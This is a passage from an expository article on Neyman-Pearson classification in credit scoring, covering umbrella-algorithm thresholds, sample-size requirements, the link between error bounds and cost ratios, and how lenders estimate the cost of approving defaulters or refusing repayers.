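| 92nd score | 8 | 32% |
| 93rd score | 7 | 21% |
| 94th score | 6 | 12% |
| 95th score | 5 | 5.8% |
| 96th score | 4 | 2.4% |

With δ = 5%, the lender has to use the 96th score, so only 4 of the 100 may pass.

The proof holds for score distributions of any shape, and tied scores can only make a violation less likely than v(k). The model doesn't have to be good or well calibrated either. A lender with a poor model still keeps its type I error below α with the stated probability, but it refuses more people who would have repaid. The proof requires the held-out defaulters to be independent draws from the same population as future applicants who would default, and past borrowers may not meet that condition.

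Because the split is random, two lenders with identical data could get different thresholds. Tong and colleagues suggest repeating the split several times and combining the resulting classifiers by vote. In their simulations, this lowered the type II error and made it less variable while the type I error stayed under control. Their proof, however, covers only a single split.

*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the algorithm to data arranged in multi-dimensional arrays, with α and δ both set to 10% by default. Fan and colleagues extended the algorithm to two thresholds so that a lender can also limit the gap in refusal rates between groups.

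### How many defaulters does a bound require?

The strictest threshold that the algorithm can choose is the highest held-out score, which none of the held-out defaulters exceeds. Even this threshold is too low if all n of them happen to score below q, and the probability of that is (1 − α)^n. To keep it at or below δ, the lender needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At δ = 5%, this requires 29 held-out defaulters for a bound of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or about 3/α. (Tong and colleagues give 45 for the 10% bound and 29 for a 5% bound with δ = 10%, but their formula shows that they swapped the two numbers.) The algorithm holds out only half of the defaulters, so the lender needs about twice as many in total.

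The Give Me Some Credit data include roughly 10,000 seriously delinquent borrowers, which would be enough to guarantee a bound as low as 0.1%. A small lender with 200 past defaults could hold out 100 of them, which would not be enough to guarantee a bound below about 3%.

A lender with barely enough held-out defaulters refuses more applicants who would have repaid. The next table shows the algorithm's results for the worked example with α = 10% and δ = 5%. The error rates are medians over random samples of held-out defaulters.

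| Held-out defaulters | How many may pass | True type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 2.4% | 49% |
| 100 | 4 | 4.7% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 84 | 8.5% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 950 | 9.5% | 25% |
| Score distributions known | – | 10% | 24% |

With 100 held-out defaulters, the lender aims for a 10% error rate and typically ends up below 5%. It refuses about 120 more repayers per 1,000 applicants than a lender that knew the distributions would. With 1,000 held-out defaulters, most of that difference disappears. But holding out more defaulters leaves fewer for training, which may make the model worse at ranking applicants.

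Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, propose choosing the split from the data instead of always using halves, which reduced the type II error. They also propose a method for samples that are too small for the algorithm, such as a well-known lung cancer dataset in which 31 of 181 patients have mesothelioma, fewer than the 59 held-out cases needed for a 5% bound. This method assumes that the measurements in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread and correlations, and calculates the threshold from the fitted curves. It has no minimum sample size, but its guarantee depends on that assumption being correct.

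*Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) tested a different method that relies on the same assumption. The method was meant to have a 90% chance of missing at most 10% of cancers. When the assumption was true, it met the 10% limit in 77% to 82% of simulated samples. When the biomarkers of the cancer patients were correlated and differed in spread, it met the limit in about half of the samples with 100 patients and in only 17% of those with 500. More data made the result worse, presumably because the method's threshold varied less around the wrong value.

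Tong and colleagues also offer a chart, the NP-ROC band, for users who have no α in mind. For each bound, it shows a range that contains the type II error with high probability. They applied it to 6,365 historical observations used to forecast state-led mass killings, only 60 of which preceded the start of a killing. With a random forest and δ = 10%, they judged a 20% bound on missed killings reasonable for political scientists who want a type II error of no more than 40%. The guarantee holds for each bound separately, so someone who picks the most attractive point on the whole band has a somewhat higher chance of a violation than δ.

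### On average or with high probability?

The umbrella algorithm limits the chance that a particular classifier's type I error exceeds α. A weaker requirement is that the type I error average at most α over all the samples the lender might have drawn. Huang calls the two approaches control in probability and control in expectation.

The difference is large in small samples. Suppose again that the lender holds out 100 defaulters, and that one more person applies who would default. If all 101 come from the same population and no scores are tied, the new applicant is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. With the threshold at the 91st held-out score, the new applicant passes only by ranking in the top 10, which has a probability of 10/101, or 9.9%. Control on average therefore lets 9 held-out defaulters pass, while control with high probability lets 4 pass. But the table for 100 defaulters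 shows that a threshold at the 91st score leads to an error rate above the bound 45% of the time.

This ranking argument is the basis of conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach guarantees to the output of any model. Conformal risk control extends the argument from yes-or-no mistakes to other losses that have a maximum and never rise as the rule becomes stricter. A lender with a cap on loan size could use this method to limit the average amount it lends per would-be defaulter. The guarantee again holds on average over samples.

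Learn then Test, a related procedure, gives a guarantee with high probability. The lender treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis that the type I error is above α, tests it on held-out cases, and keeps those for which it can reject the hypothesis. It has to correct for testing several candidates, but it can test each at the full level δ if it starts from the strictest threshold and stops the first time it cannot reject the hypothesis. With 100 held-out defaulters, α = 10% and δ = 5%, a binomial test rejects the hypothesis when at most 4 pass the threshold, the same number as in the umbrella algorithm. Learn then Test is more general because it can also handle several settings at once and losses that do not move steadily in one direction as a setting changes.

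A lender that builds one model and uses it for years has good reason to want a bound that holds with high probability, because it depends on that one model's error rate. A bound that holds on average makes more sense for a firm that runs many separate models, because those with error rates below the bound can offset those above it.

Both versions are harder to achieve when there are too few cases to hold any out. Huang studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted measurements, and used the same data to choose the weights and the threshold. In a simulated cancer test with six biomarkers and a 5% limit on missed cancers, the classifier missed 10.6% of cancers on average when fitted to 100 patients and 100 healthy people, and 6.8% when fitted to 500 of each. The weights that perform best in a sample do so partly by chance, so their error in that sample is lower than it would be on new cases.

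Huang's correction estimates how much too low the threshold is. It repeatedly splits the data in half, learns the weights on one half, and compares the threshold that seems right on that half with the one needed on the other. It then moves the final threshold by the average gap, scaled down because the full sample is larger. This reduced the average share of missed cancers to 6.0% with 100 people per group and 5.2% with 500. In the smaller sample, the type II error rose from 44% to 56.5%. The best linear classifier that keeps to the 5% limit has a type II error of 53%, so the uncorrected classifier could reach 44% only by exceeding the limit.

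To keep the error rate below the bound with high probability, Huang combined this correction with a binomial margin. The target was again a 90% probability of missing at most 10% of cancers. Across all the simulations, classifiers with the margin alone met the 10% limit in 60.5% to 86.1% of samples, and those with both adjustments met it in 83.1% to 92.5%. The method's theoretical guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, whereas the umbrella algorithm's holds exactly at any sample size above the minimum. The advantage of Huang's method is that it uses every case for training.

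Scott (2005), in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification*, questions whether a strict cut-off is the right standard at all. Nobody can be sure from a finite sample whether a classifier meets the bound. Many users would also accept a small overshoot if it greatly reduced the other error. Scott proposes to compare classifiers by

score = max(0, type I error − α) / α + type II error

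where lower is better. With α = 10%, a classifier with a type I error of 11% is penalised as much as if its type II error were ten percentage points higher. In the worked example, moving from 10% to 11% lowers the type II error by less than two points, so the overshoot isn't worth it. Dividing by α makes the penalty large enough that the best possible classifier under the bound also has the best score. Scott's measure is useful for comparing models. It is less suitable if the bound comes from a regulator, who may not accept any trade beyond the limit.

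### More than two classes

A lender may want to distinguish borrowers who pay on time, those who pay late and those who default, and to bound the error rate separately for each group it worries about. In *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, Tian and Feng (2021) minimise a weighted sum of the class error rates subject to such bounds.

Several bounds may be impossible to satisfy together, even with only two classes. In the worked example, no threshold keeps both error rates at or below 10%, because a type I error rate of 10% already means a type II error rate of 24%. The lender can always satisfy a single bound by refusing everybody.

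Tian and Feng attach an adjustable penalty to each bound, which turns the task into a cost-sensitive one. For given penalties, the best rule multiplies the estimated probability of each class by a weight and picks the class with the largest product. Their algorithm searches for the penalties at which this classifier meets the bounds. For any set of penalties, the lowest possible sum of weighted error and penalties is a lower limit on the weighted error of every classifier that meets the bounds. If the error weights add up to 1, the weighted error cannot exceed 1, so a lower limit above 1 proves that no classifier can meet all the bounds. The method controls the error rates only approximately, because each may exceed its bound by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

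Tong and colleagues sketch a way to extend the umbrella algorithm to classes with a clear order of priority, such as a dangerous cancer, a less dangerous one and a benign tumour. They set a threshold for the dangerous cancer from held-out cases of it, then set one for the less dangerous cancer in the same way. The second threshold limits how often the classifier labels a less dangerous cancer benign, but not how often it labels one dangerous, so the total error rate for that class can still exceed its bound.

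## Are cost weights and error bounds two ways of stating the same choice?

If a lender knew exactly what share of applicants would default, and how scores were distributed among those who would default and those who would repay, every error bound would lead to the same decisions as some cost ratio. In the worked example, a 10% bound on the type I error gives the same threshold as a cost ratio of about 16. Real lenders have to estimate both from past loans, and then the two methods can produce quite different classifiers.

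### From a bound to a cost ratio

In symbols, the lender wants the lowest type II error e₂ for which the type I error e₁ is at most α. A standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a penalty, which gives an expression called the Lagrangian:

e₂ + λ(e₁ − α)

Let e₁ and e₂ be the type I and type II error rates, and α the bound on e₁. The lender minimises the total e₂ + λ(e₁ − α), in which each percentage point of type I error adds λ points. For a given λ, the term λα is constant, so this is the same as minimising e₂ + λe₁. The lender then adjusts λ until the best rule has a type I error of exactly α. No other rule within the bound can have a lower type II error, because its total would then be lower than the minimum.

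A lender that minimises costs has almost the same task. With a base rate π, a cost a for each approved defaulter and a cost b for each refused repayer, its expected cost per applicant is π·a·e₁ + (1 − π)·b·e₂. Dividing by (1 − π)·b turns this into e₂ plus a multiple of e₁, and the two tasks coincide when

a/b = λ × (1 − π)/π

The right λ is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which in the worked example is e^(2t − 2). The base rate of 10% contributes a factor of 9.

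| Bound | Threshold | Type II error | λ | Implied cost ratio | Highest default risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 24% | 1.8 | 16 | 6% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 36% | 3.6 | 33 | 3% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 63% | 14.2 | 128 | 0.8% |

Tian and Feng use the same penalty in a version where the lender already attaches some weight to the bounded error. Suppose a lender's accounts give a cost ratio of 5, which leads to a type I error of 24%. Meeting a 10% bound would require a ratio of 16, so the penalty would be 11. With a 30% bound, the penalty would be zero because the lender already meets the bound.

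### The slope of the ROC curve

λ is the steepness of the ROC curve at the bound, with type I error on the horizontal axis and type II error on the vertical. At 10%, the curve falls by about 1.8 points for each point to the right. Among 1,000 applicants, one point of type I error is one defaulter, and 1.8 points of type II error are about 16 repayers. So at this bound, keeping out one more defaulter means refusing about 16 more people who would have repaid. If the lender thinks a default is less than 16 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it should loosen the bound.

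In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett plot classifiers by their error rates. Classifiers with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the cost ratio and the class proportions. Lines for different expected costs are parallel, and the best choice is a classifier on the lowest-cost line that any available classifier reaches.

The implied cost ratio applies only to the last defaulter kept out. Compared with approving everyone, a 10% bound keeps out 90 defaulters but also refuses 213 repayers, an average of 2.4 per defaulter. A lender that looked only at this average would greatly underestimate how many more repayers it would refuse by tightening the bound.

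### Why a bound does not reveal its cost ratio

Fan and colleagues note that the two methods correspond one to one in the population, but that the exact costs cannot be worked out from a bound alone. The formula for converting a bound into a cost ratio also requires the base rate and the score distributions of both classes.

If 30% of applicants would default instead of 10%, the threshold for a 10% bound stays the same, but the implied cost ratio drops from 16 to about 4. A better model can have a similar effect. Suppose the default rate stays at 10%, but repayers' scores now follow N(3,1) instead of N(2,1). Under the same 10% bound, the type II error falls from 24% to 4%, and the implied cost ratio falls from 16 to 4.7. The lender now acts as if defaults mattered much less than before, without anyone having decided that they do. A lender that kept the ratio at 16 would use part of the improvement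 to cut its type I error from 10% to 4.6%.

This also limits how far one institution can use another's bound. Two lenders with the same 10% bound may be accepting very different trade-offs between defaults and refusals, which is one reason for the objection that bounds hide costs.

### When the score has only a few levels

A smooth ROC curve has one slope at each point, so each bound has one implied ratio. But many lenders sort applicants into a few grades. Suppose the top grade contains 5% of would-be defaulters and 60% of would-be repayers, the middle grade 10% and 20%, and the bottom grade everyone else. With a 10% bound, the lender can approve only the top grade, and the same is true of any bound from 5% to just under 15%.

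Approving only the top grade is also the cheapest policy for any cost ratio between 18 and 108. Among 1,000 applicants, the middle grade has 180 repayers and 10 defaulters, so it is worth approving only if the ratio is below 18. The top grade has 540 repayers and 5 defaulters, so it is worth approving up to a ratio of 108. The 10% bound therefore implies only that the ratio is between 18 and 108.

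The lender could use up the rest of its bound by approving a random half of the middle grade, which gives a type I error of exactly 10% and a type II error of 30%. Provost and Fawcett prove that randomising between two classifiers in this way can achieve any pair of error rates on the straight line between theirs. A lender that minimises expected cost never needs to randomise, because it can approve the whole middle grade if the cost ratio is below 18 and none of it if the ratio is above 18. No cost ratio makes approving half the grade the only best policy. Tian and Feng warn that their conversion from bounds to costs can fail for such data unless the classifier is allowed to randomise.

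### Converting a trained classifier

Li and colleagues found two situations in which the correspondence still holds when a lender has only a trained model and a sample of past cases.

One case is a lender that applies its costs after training. Suppose the umbrella algorithm sets a threshold of 94% on the estimated probability of repayment. A lender minimising cost would choose the same threshold if its cost ratio were 0.94/0.06, or about 16, so the two classifiers would be identical. This holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, but the ratio then no longer measures the real trade-off between defaulters and repayers.

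The other situation involves methods such as naive Bayes, in which the class shares enter as separate numbers. The lender can replace these shares with the two costs and classify at a cut-off of 1/2. A cost ratio of 1.8 then reproduces the 94% threshold in the worked example. The classifier is the same as before, but these costs apply to the two error rates, whereas the ratio of 16 applies to individual people. Anyone who compares published cost ratios has to check whether they apply to error rates or to people.

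Both conversions start from a classifier already built to meet an error bound, so they can express its threshold as a cost ratio but cannot help find that threshold. Li and colleagues found no general conversion for methods that resample the data or weight mistakes during training. Those methods change the score as well as the threshold.

In the opposite direction, from costs to a bound, Li and colleagues think it impossible to choose a bound and a violation rate that would make the umbrella algorithm reproduce a given cost-sensitive classifier. But a lender can use their method, TUBEc, to estimate an upper limit on that classifier's type I error. TUBEc draws many new samples from the scores of held-out priority cases, calculates a limit from each, and reports a high percentile of those limits. In simulations with 50 to 200 held-out cases and a 10% violation rate, the reported limit was below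 the true type I error in 3% to 8% of samples, while the error rate observed on the same cases was below it in 46% to 62%.

A related method, TUBE, lets the lender use all its data for training. It takes the error rate on the training cases, which is usually too low, and adds a correction estimated by repeatedly splitting the data. The resulting limit on the error rate has no formal guarantee. On normally distributed data, the limit was too low in at most 15% of runs. On data from a mixture of normal distributions, with gradient boosting and only 250 training cases, it was too low in 28% to 54% of runs.

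### Tuning the costs until the error looks right

According to Li and colleagues, many users of cost-sensitive learning cannot say what their costs are. They try a range of costs, measure the type I error of each resulting classifier on separate data, and keep the one whose error is just below their target. In effect, they are setting an error bound and adjusting the cost to meet it.

Li and colleagues simulated this practice with a 10% target. Each training set had 1,000 cases, about half from the priority class, and 30 features. They tried 25 cost settings and kept the lowest whose error on held-out cases was at most 10%. They measured the true error on a million new cases, and repeated the procedure 200 times. For comparison, they ran the umbrella algorithm with a permitted violation rate of 10%. The table shows how often the true type I error exceeded 10%.

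| Model | Normal data: tuned costs | Normal data: umbrella | Heavy-tailed data: tuned costs | Heavy-tailed data: umbrella | Mixture data: tuned costs | Mixture data: umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 82.5% | 11% | 32% | 0% | 22.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 41% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 22.5% | 0.5% |
| Logistic regression | 38.5% | 5.5% | 0% | 0% | 19.5% | 0% |
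| Naive Bayes | 50.5% | 8% | 0% | 1.5% | 28% | 0% |

The normal data give the fairest comparison. In theory, the umbrella algorithm's violation rate does not depend on the shape of the score distribution if the scores are continuous, so it should be about the same for all three kinds of data. The near-zero rates for the other two suggest that something besides the choice of method lowered the error there.

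Picking the best of 25 classifiers probably made the tuned costs look safer than they were, since one may pass by chance on the held-out cases. This could explain why gradient boosting did worst, as its retrained models may differ more between cost settings.

Li and colleagues propose a fix called TUBE-CS. It still searches over costs, but chooses the lowest cost for which TUBE's upper limit, rather than the observed error, is within the target. They tested it on the normal data with a 5% bound and a permitted violation rate of 10%. The next table again shows violation rates.

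| Model | Tuned costs | TUBE-CS | TUBEc-CS | Umbrella algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62.5% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.5% | 10.5% | 3% | 6.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 66.5% | 19.5% | 22% | 2% |
| Random forest | 30% | 3% | 0.5% | 5.5% |

TUBE-CS removed most of the violations but still broke the bound too often with gradient boosting. Its type II error was generally lower than the umbrella algorithm's because it trains on all the priority cases. TUBEc-CS, which holds some of them out, did not have this advantage. Li and colleagues recommend the umbrella algorithm whenever the bound is strict, and TUBE-CS when the user can accept a looser guarantee or has too few priority cases for the umbrella algorithm.

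They also compared tuned costs with TUBE-CS on four real datasets, covering diabetes, thyroid disease, breast lesions and bank marketing. TUBE-CS controlled the type I error clearly better on all four. The datasets were too small for them to calculate true violation rates.

### A comparison with more data for tuning

Tuned costs may fail only because the held-out sample is small. A simulation by Fan and colleagues bears on this because it gave the cost-weighted method much more data. The simulation had two groups of applicants and two limits, one on the type I error and one on the gap between the groups' type II errors. The cost-weighted method therefore needed three costs, one for each error and one for the gap. Using 20,000 cases, Fan and colleagues searched for the combination of costs that gave the lowest type II error while meeting both limits. They then applied those costs to 1,000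 new datasets, each with 1,600 priority cases and 2,400 others for training.

The cost-weighted method broke the type I bound in 64% to 88% of runs, depending on the limits. The two bound-based methods kept violations within their 5% target in every setting. One is more cautious because it applies the type I bound to each group separately, while the other applies it to both groups together. The table gives the results when the groups' refusal rates could differ by at most ten percentage points.

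| Method | Type I bound | Average type I error | Runs above the bound | Average type II error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighted | 10% | 10.2% | 64% | 40% |
| Bound-based, separate | 10% | 3.8% | 0% | 65% |
| Bound-based, joint | 10% | 8.1% | 3% | 49% |
| Cost-weighted | 20% | 20.6% | 81% | 19% |
| Bound-based, separate | 20% | 8.5% | 0% | 47% |
| Bound-based, joint | 20% | 17.6% | 4% | 26% |

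The cost-weighted method often missed the bound, but not by much, and its average error was within one percentage point of the target in every setting. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it wasn't designed to meet a bound with high probability. It also refused far fewer people who would have repaid. Someone who cares about average performance could reasonably prefer it.

### Does a safety margin remove the difference?

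Fan and colleagues' standard errors imply that the cost-weighted method's type I error had a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across runs. Its average was 10.2%, so it would have exceeded the 10% bound in more than half of the runs. If they had tuned the costs to give an average of 8.9%, and the variation had stayed the same, only about 5% of runs would have exceeded the bound. The type II error would probably have risen from 40% to 43% or 44%, still below the joint bound-based method's 49%. This remaining advantage is not surprising, since the cost-weighted method had 20,000 extra cases for tuning.

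On this rough estimate, most of the difference in violation rates comes from the missing margin and very little from using costs. But the right margin is easy to calculate after 1,000 simulated runs, and harder for a lender with only one set of past loans.

The lender can find the margin from that single sample with the procedure introduced in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). The procedure can test cost ratios as easily as thresholds. Its guarantee covers every setting that passes the test, so the lender can pick the one with the lowest observed type II error.

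The margin the lender needs depends on how it searches the cost ratios. Suppose it has 100 held-out defaulters, a 10% bound, a 5% violation rate and 25 candidate ratios. If it tests them in any order and divides the 5% equally among them, a ratio passes only if at most 2 of the 100 defaulters would get a loan. If it starts with the highest ratio and stops at the first failure, it can allow up to 4, as the umbrella algorithm does. So for a fixed score, tuning the cost ratio with a proper margin gives essentially the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm.

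The margin also changes the implied cost ratio. The figures below are for the worked example with a 10% bound and a 5% violation rate, and they use the median threshold for each sample size.

| Held-out defaulters | Typical type I error | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.4% | 64 |
| 100 | 4.7% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 8.5% | 19 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 17 |
| Distributions known | 10% | 16 |

Two lenders with the same bound, the same applicants and equally good scores can therefore reject very different numbers of repayers to avoid one more defaulter, only because one has more past defaults on record. Some effect of this kind is unavoidable if the lender wants a guarantee that it will stay within the bound. The best rule has an error rate exactly at the bound, so a classifier that approaches that rule as the data grow can still exceed the bound at any finite sample size, as Huang points out.

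A lender that takes its costs from its accounts has no similar reason to add a margin. At a cost ratio of 5, the best threshold in the worked example gives a type I error of 24% and mistakes that cost 208 per 1,000 applicants. If sampling error moves the type I error to 22% or 26%, the cost rises only to about 209 in either case. A lender with a 24% bound, however, would meet it at 22% and break it at 26%.

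## Why is it hard to say what a mistake costs?

A lender's accounts record what it lent, earned and wrote off, but not what a mistake costs. To work that out, the lender has to combine several amounts and decide what would have happened to the money otherwise.

### Building the cost from its parts

Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues (2014), in *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*, give a simple starting point. The cost of approving a defaulter, as a share of the loan, is

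loss given default × exposure at default / principal

The principal is the amount lent, the exposure at default is what the borrower still owes when payments stop, and the loss given default is the share of that debt the lender never recovers. The cost of refusing a repayer is the return on the loan. For M equal monthly payments at a monthly interest rate r, it is

return = rM / [1 − (1 + r)^(−M)] − 1

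On a three-year loan of $10,000 at 1% a month, a borrower who repays in full pays $332 a month and $1,957 in total interest, which is 19.6% of the amount lent. A borrower who stops after 12 payments still owes $7,056, and if the lender recovers 40% of that, it loses $4,234. The loss depends heavily on when the borrower stops paying. At the same recovery rate, the lender loses $6,000 if the borrower never pays anything and $2,243 if the borrower stops after 24 payments.

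Verbraken and colleagues mean the return to be net of funding and operating costs, but the formula gives all the interest, so the lender has to subtract those costs. The table shows how the cost ratio changes with this and other choices, for a defaulter who stops after 12 payments and a lender who borrows at 5% a year and spends $50 a year servicing a loan.

| What the lender counts | Cost of a default | Cost of a refusal | Cost ratio | Probability cut-off |
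|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Unrecovered debt against all interest | $4,234 | $1,957 | 2.2 | 32% |
| B. As A, but interest net of funding and servicing | $4,234 | $992 | 4.3 | 19% |
| C. As B, less the net interest the defaulter paid before stopping | $3,676 | $992 | 3.7 | 21% |
| D. As C, plus $500 of future business lost with each refused repayer | $3,676 | $1,492 | 2.5 | 29% |
| E. As C, but the money would otherwise earn $700 | $4,376 | $292 | 15 | 6% |

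The last row makes the largest difference. A lender with more good applicants than it has money to fund can lend to somebody else when it refuses a repayer, so the refusal costs it only the difference between the two profits. Approving a defaulter costs it the loss plus the $700 it could have earned elsewhere. In the credit example in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that a lender usually replaces a refused customer, so the cost of the refusal depends on the profit and risk of a typical customer. A lender with spare money and few applicants should use row C or D instead. An applicant with a 15% risk of default is therefore worth approving for only one of these lenders.

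The cost of a mistake also depends on the interest rate. At 2% a month instead of 1%, the interest in the example rises from $1,957 to $4,124, so refusing a borrower who would have repaid costs more, and the lender can accept more risk. But a higher rate also raises payments, which may cause some borrowers to default who would otherwise have repaid.

These figures also differ between customers. Lombardo and colleagues simulated loans using incomes and debts from the Give Me Some Credit data, over many combinations of default rate and cost ratio. In the median case, the standard deviation of the cost was 0.16 times the average for approved defaulters and 2.4 times the average for refused repayers. Average costs still ranked classifiers in nearly the right order. In a parallel simulation of customers leaving a telephone company, averages became unreliable when about 2% of customers or fewer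 brought in 60% or more of the revenue. But Lombardo and colleagues assigned the predictions at random. If a real credit model makes its mistakes mostly on large loans or mostly on small ones, as it may, average costs could mislead a lender sooner than the simulation suggests.

### What the accounts leave out

None of the figures so far includes the harm to applicants. Someone wrongly refused may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher price, and a borrower may be worse off with a loan they turn out to be unable to afford. Neither loss appears in the lender's accounts unless a court or regulator makes the lender pay for it, or the customer leaves.

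*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) has a formula for one part of this. It sets one social cost for refusing a person who would repay and another for refusing a person who would default. If the probability of repayment is 1 − p, then

expected social cost of a refusal = (1 − p) × cost for a repayer + p × cost for a defaulter

The second term allows for the fact that a refusal may hurt even people who would have defaulted. It lowers the extra cost of approving a defaulter, because refusing that person now has a cost too.

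Adding such harms can move the cost ratio in either direction. Suppose the lender loses $5,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a good loan, a ratio of 5. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant $1,000, the ratio falls to 2.5. If instead a default also costs the borrower $5,000 in distress and lost access to credit, and a wrongful refusal costs the applicant nothing, the ratio rises to 10. With both harms included, the ratio is back at 5, but each mistake costs twice as much. An estimate of social cost also has to exclude transfers. Part of what the lender loses on a default is money the borrower has already spent on something useful, so that part is not a loss to the two of them together.

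Putting dollar figures on these harms is harder than calculating interest. If the figures are based on what applicants would pay to avoid a refusal, a rich applicant counts for more than a poor one simply because the rich applicant has more money.

### The German credit matrix

One lending ratio has had a long life in machine learning. The German credit dataset came with this cost matrix, which Elkan reproduces:

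| | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 5 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 |

Elkan reconstructs the informal reasoning behind it. Correct decisions cost nothing, a bad loan costs its principal of 5, and refusing a good customer costs the forgone profit of 1. This assumes that the lender recovers nothing after a default and earns 20% on a good loan. If it recovered half of the principal, a bad loan would cost 2.5 times as much as refusing a good customer.

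Elkan objects that the entries do not share a baseline. The 5 is money that leaves the bank, while the 1 is money it never received. When the bank refuses an applicant, its cash does not change, whether or not that person would have repaid, so Elkan argues that the two entries in the bottom row must be equal.

He tests the matrix on two groups of four customers. The first has one customer of each type: an approved defaulter, an approved repayer, a refused defaulter and a refused repayer. The bank loses 5 and earns 1, so its assets fall by 4. In the second group, all four customers receive loans and repay them, so the bank's assets rise by 4. The two results differ by 8, but according to the matrix the first group costs 6 and the second costs 0, a difference of only 6.

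The objection is correct as accounting, but it does not change any loan decision. Subtracting 1 from both entries in the "would repay" column gives the matrix used earlier, with −1 for an approved repayer and 0 for a refused one. This lowers the expected costs of approving and refusing any given applicant by the same amount, 1 − p. The cheaper decision is therefore still cheaper, and the cut-off stays at 1/6.

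Lombardo and colleagues write the same point as an equation. In the terms used here,

total cost = a × defaulters approved + b × repayers refused + cost of perfect decisions

where a and b are the extra costs of the two mistakes. The last term depends on who applied and not on what the lender decided. The two matrices have the same a and b and differ only in this term.

Elkan's two groups give different answers because one contains two repayers and the other contains four. For a fixed group of applicants, either matrix gives the right difference between any two policies. In the worked example, the German matrix puts the cost per 1,000 applicants at 208 with the threshold of 0.71 and 500 if everyone is approved, a saving of 292. In cash, the lender earns 692 with the threshold and 400 without it, also a difference of 292. Percentage changes, however, depend on the baseline. The threshold cuts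 costs by 58% under the German matrix and raises profit by 73% under the cash matrix. A lender comparing this year's total with last year's will also get the wrong comparison from the German matrix if the number of good applicants has changed.

To avoid such confusion, Elkan recommends counting benefits instead of costs and measuring each from the bank's position before the decision. The entries for refusing someone who would repay and refusing someone who would default need not be equal, however. If the person who would have repaid closes a savings account in anger, the bank is worse off than before the decision, and the two entries should differ.

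### Ratios in published work

Altman, Haldeman and Narayanan (1977), in *ZETA analysis*, made an early attempt to measure the ratio. They were building a model to predict corporate bankruptcy and considered its use by a bank that lends to companies. To estimate what a bank loses on a bad loan, they used annual reports from 26 of the largest US commercial banks and questionnaires from 33 smaller banks, covering 1971 to 1975. Banks lost between 69% and 83% of the amounts they wrote off, depending on whether one compares recoveries with write-offs from the same year or from the year before. Altman and colleagues settled on 70%.

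For the cost of refusing a good borrower, they took the interest rate on the loan minus what the bank could earn on the money elsewhere. This cost is close to zero if the bank makes another loan of equal risk that is repaid. If the bank buys government securities instead, the cost might be 2% to 4%. They chose 2%, and dividing 70 by 2 gives a cost ratio of 35.

The 70% is a one-off loss, whereas the 2% looks like an annual margin. On a five-year loan repaid in one sum at the end, the margins would add up to 10%, and the ratio would be 7. Altman and colleagues also left out legal expenses and the time staff spend on bad loans. Including these would raise the ratio.

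A cost ratio of 35 did not make their model especially strict, because they assumed that only about 2% of companies go bankrupt. At that base rate, the high cost of a missed bankruptcy and its rarity nearly cancel out, so a percentage point of type I error counts only 0.7 times as much as a percentage point of type II error. Compared with a cut-off that treated both groups as equally common and both mistakes as equally costly, the new cut-off raised missed bankruptcies from 2 to 4 out of 53 and lowered false alarms from 6 to 4 out of 58.

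Verbraken and colleagues arrived at a very different figure from about 141,000 small loans that a government organisation made to micro-entrepreneurs between 1997 and 2007. A large share of defaulters eventually repaid everything, a smaller share repaid nothing, and the losses on the rest were spread roughly evenly in between. To calculate their expected maximum profit measure, they find the best threshold for each possible size of loss and average the resulting profits. The average is an upper bound on what a lender can earn, because the lender does not know in advance how much it will recover from each defaulter. A lender that has to use one threshold for everybody needs only the average loss to set it.

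The software for this measure (Bravo, vanden Broucke and Verbraken, 2025, *Expected Maximum Profit Classification Performance Measure*) has preset values for users who do not supply their own. The presets, listed in R Documentation's *empCreditScoring*, are that 55% of defaulters repay in full, 10% repay nothing, and a good loan returns 26.44%. If the remaining 35% of defaulters cost the lender half of the loan on average, the mean loss from a default is 27.5% of the loan. The cost ratio is then 1.04, and a lender with these costs should approve anyone whose risk of default is below 49%.

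| Source of the ratio | Cost of a default | Cost of a refusal | Cost ratio | Probability cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Documentation, preset values | 27.5% of loan | 26.4% of loan | 1.04 | 49% |
| Loan simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues | $700 | $300 | 2.3 | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| German credit matrix | 5 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Singh and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
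| Altman and colleagues | 70% of loan | 2% of loan | 35 | 3% |

Only the ratios in the first and last rows are based on figures for loan losses and returns, and they are the furthest apart. Most of the gap comes from the cost of a refusal, which differs by a factor of 13, while the loss on a default differs by a factor of about 2.5 (70% against 27.5%). Altman and colleagues assume that the bank puts the money to another use, while Verbraken and colleagues count the whole return as lost. The two studies also concern different borrowers and decades, so the gap doesn't mean that either ratio is wrong. But a lender that copies one of them also adopts the assumption behind it about what happens to the money when a loan is refused.

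The cost ratio also depends on how the lender defines default. When more than half of defaulters eventually repay, "default" means something closer to "paid very late". A lender that counts only borrowers who never repay will have fewer defaulters, a higher average loss on each, and a higher cost ratio for the same loans.

The round numbers in the middle of the table are better suited to comparing methods than to setting a lender's policy.

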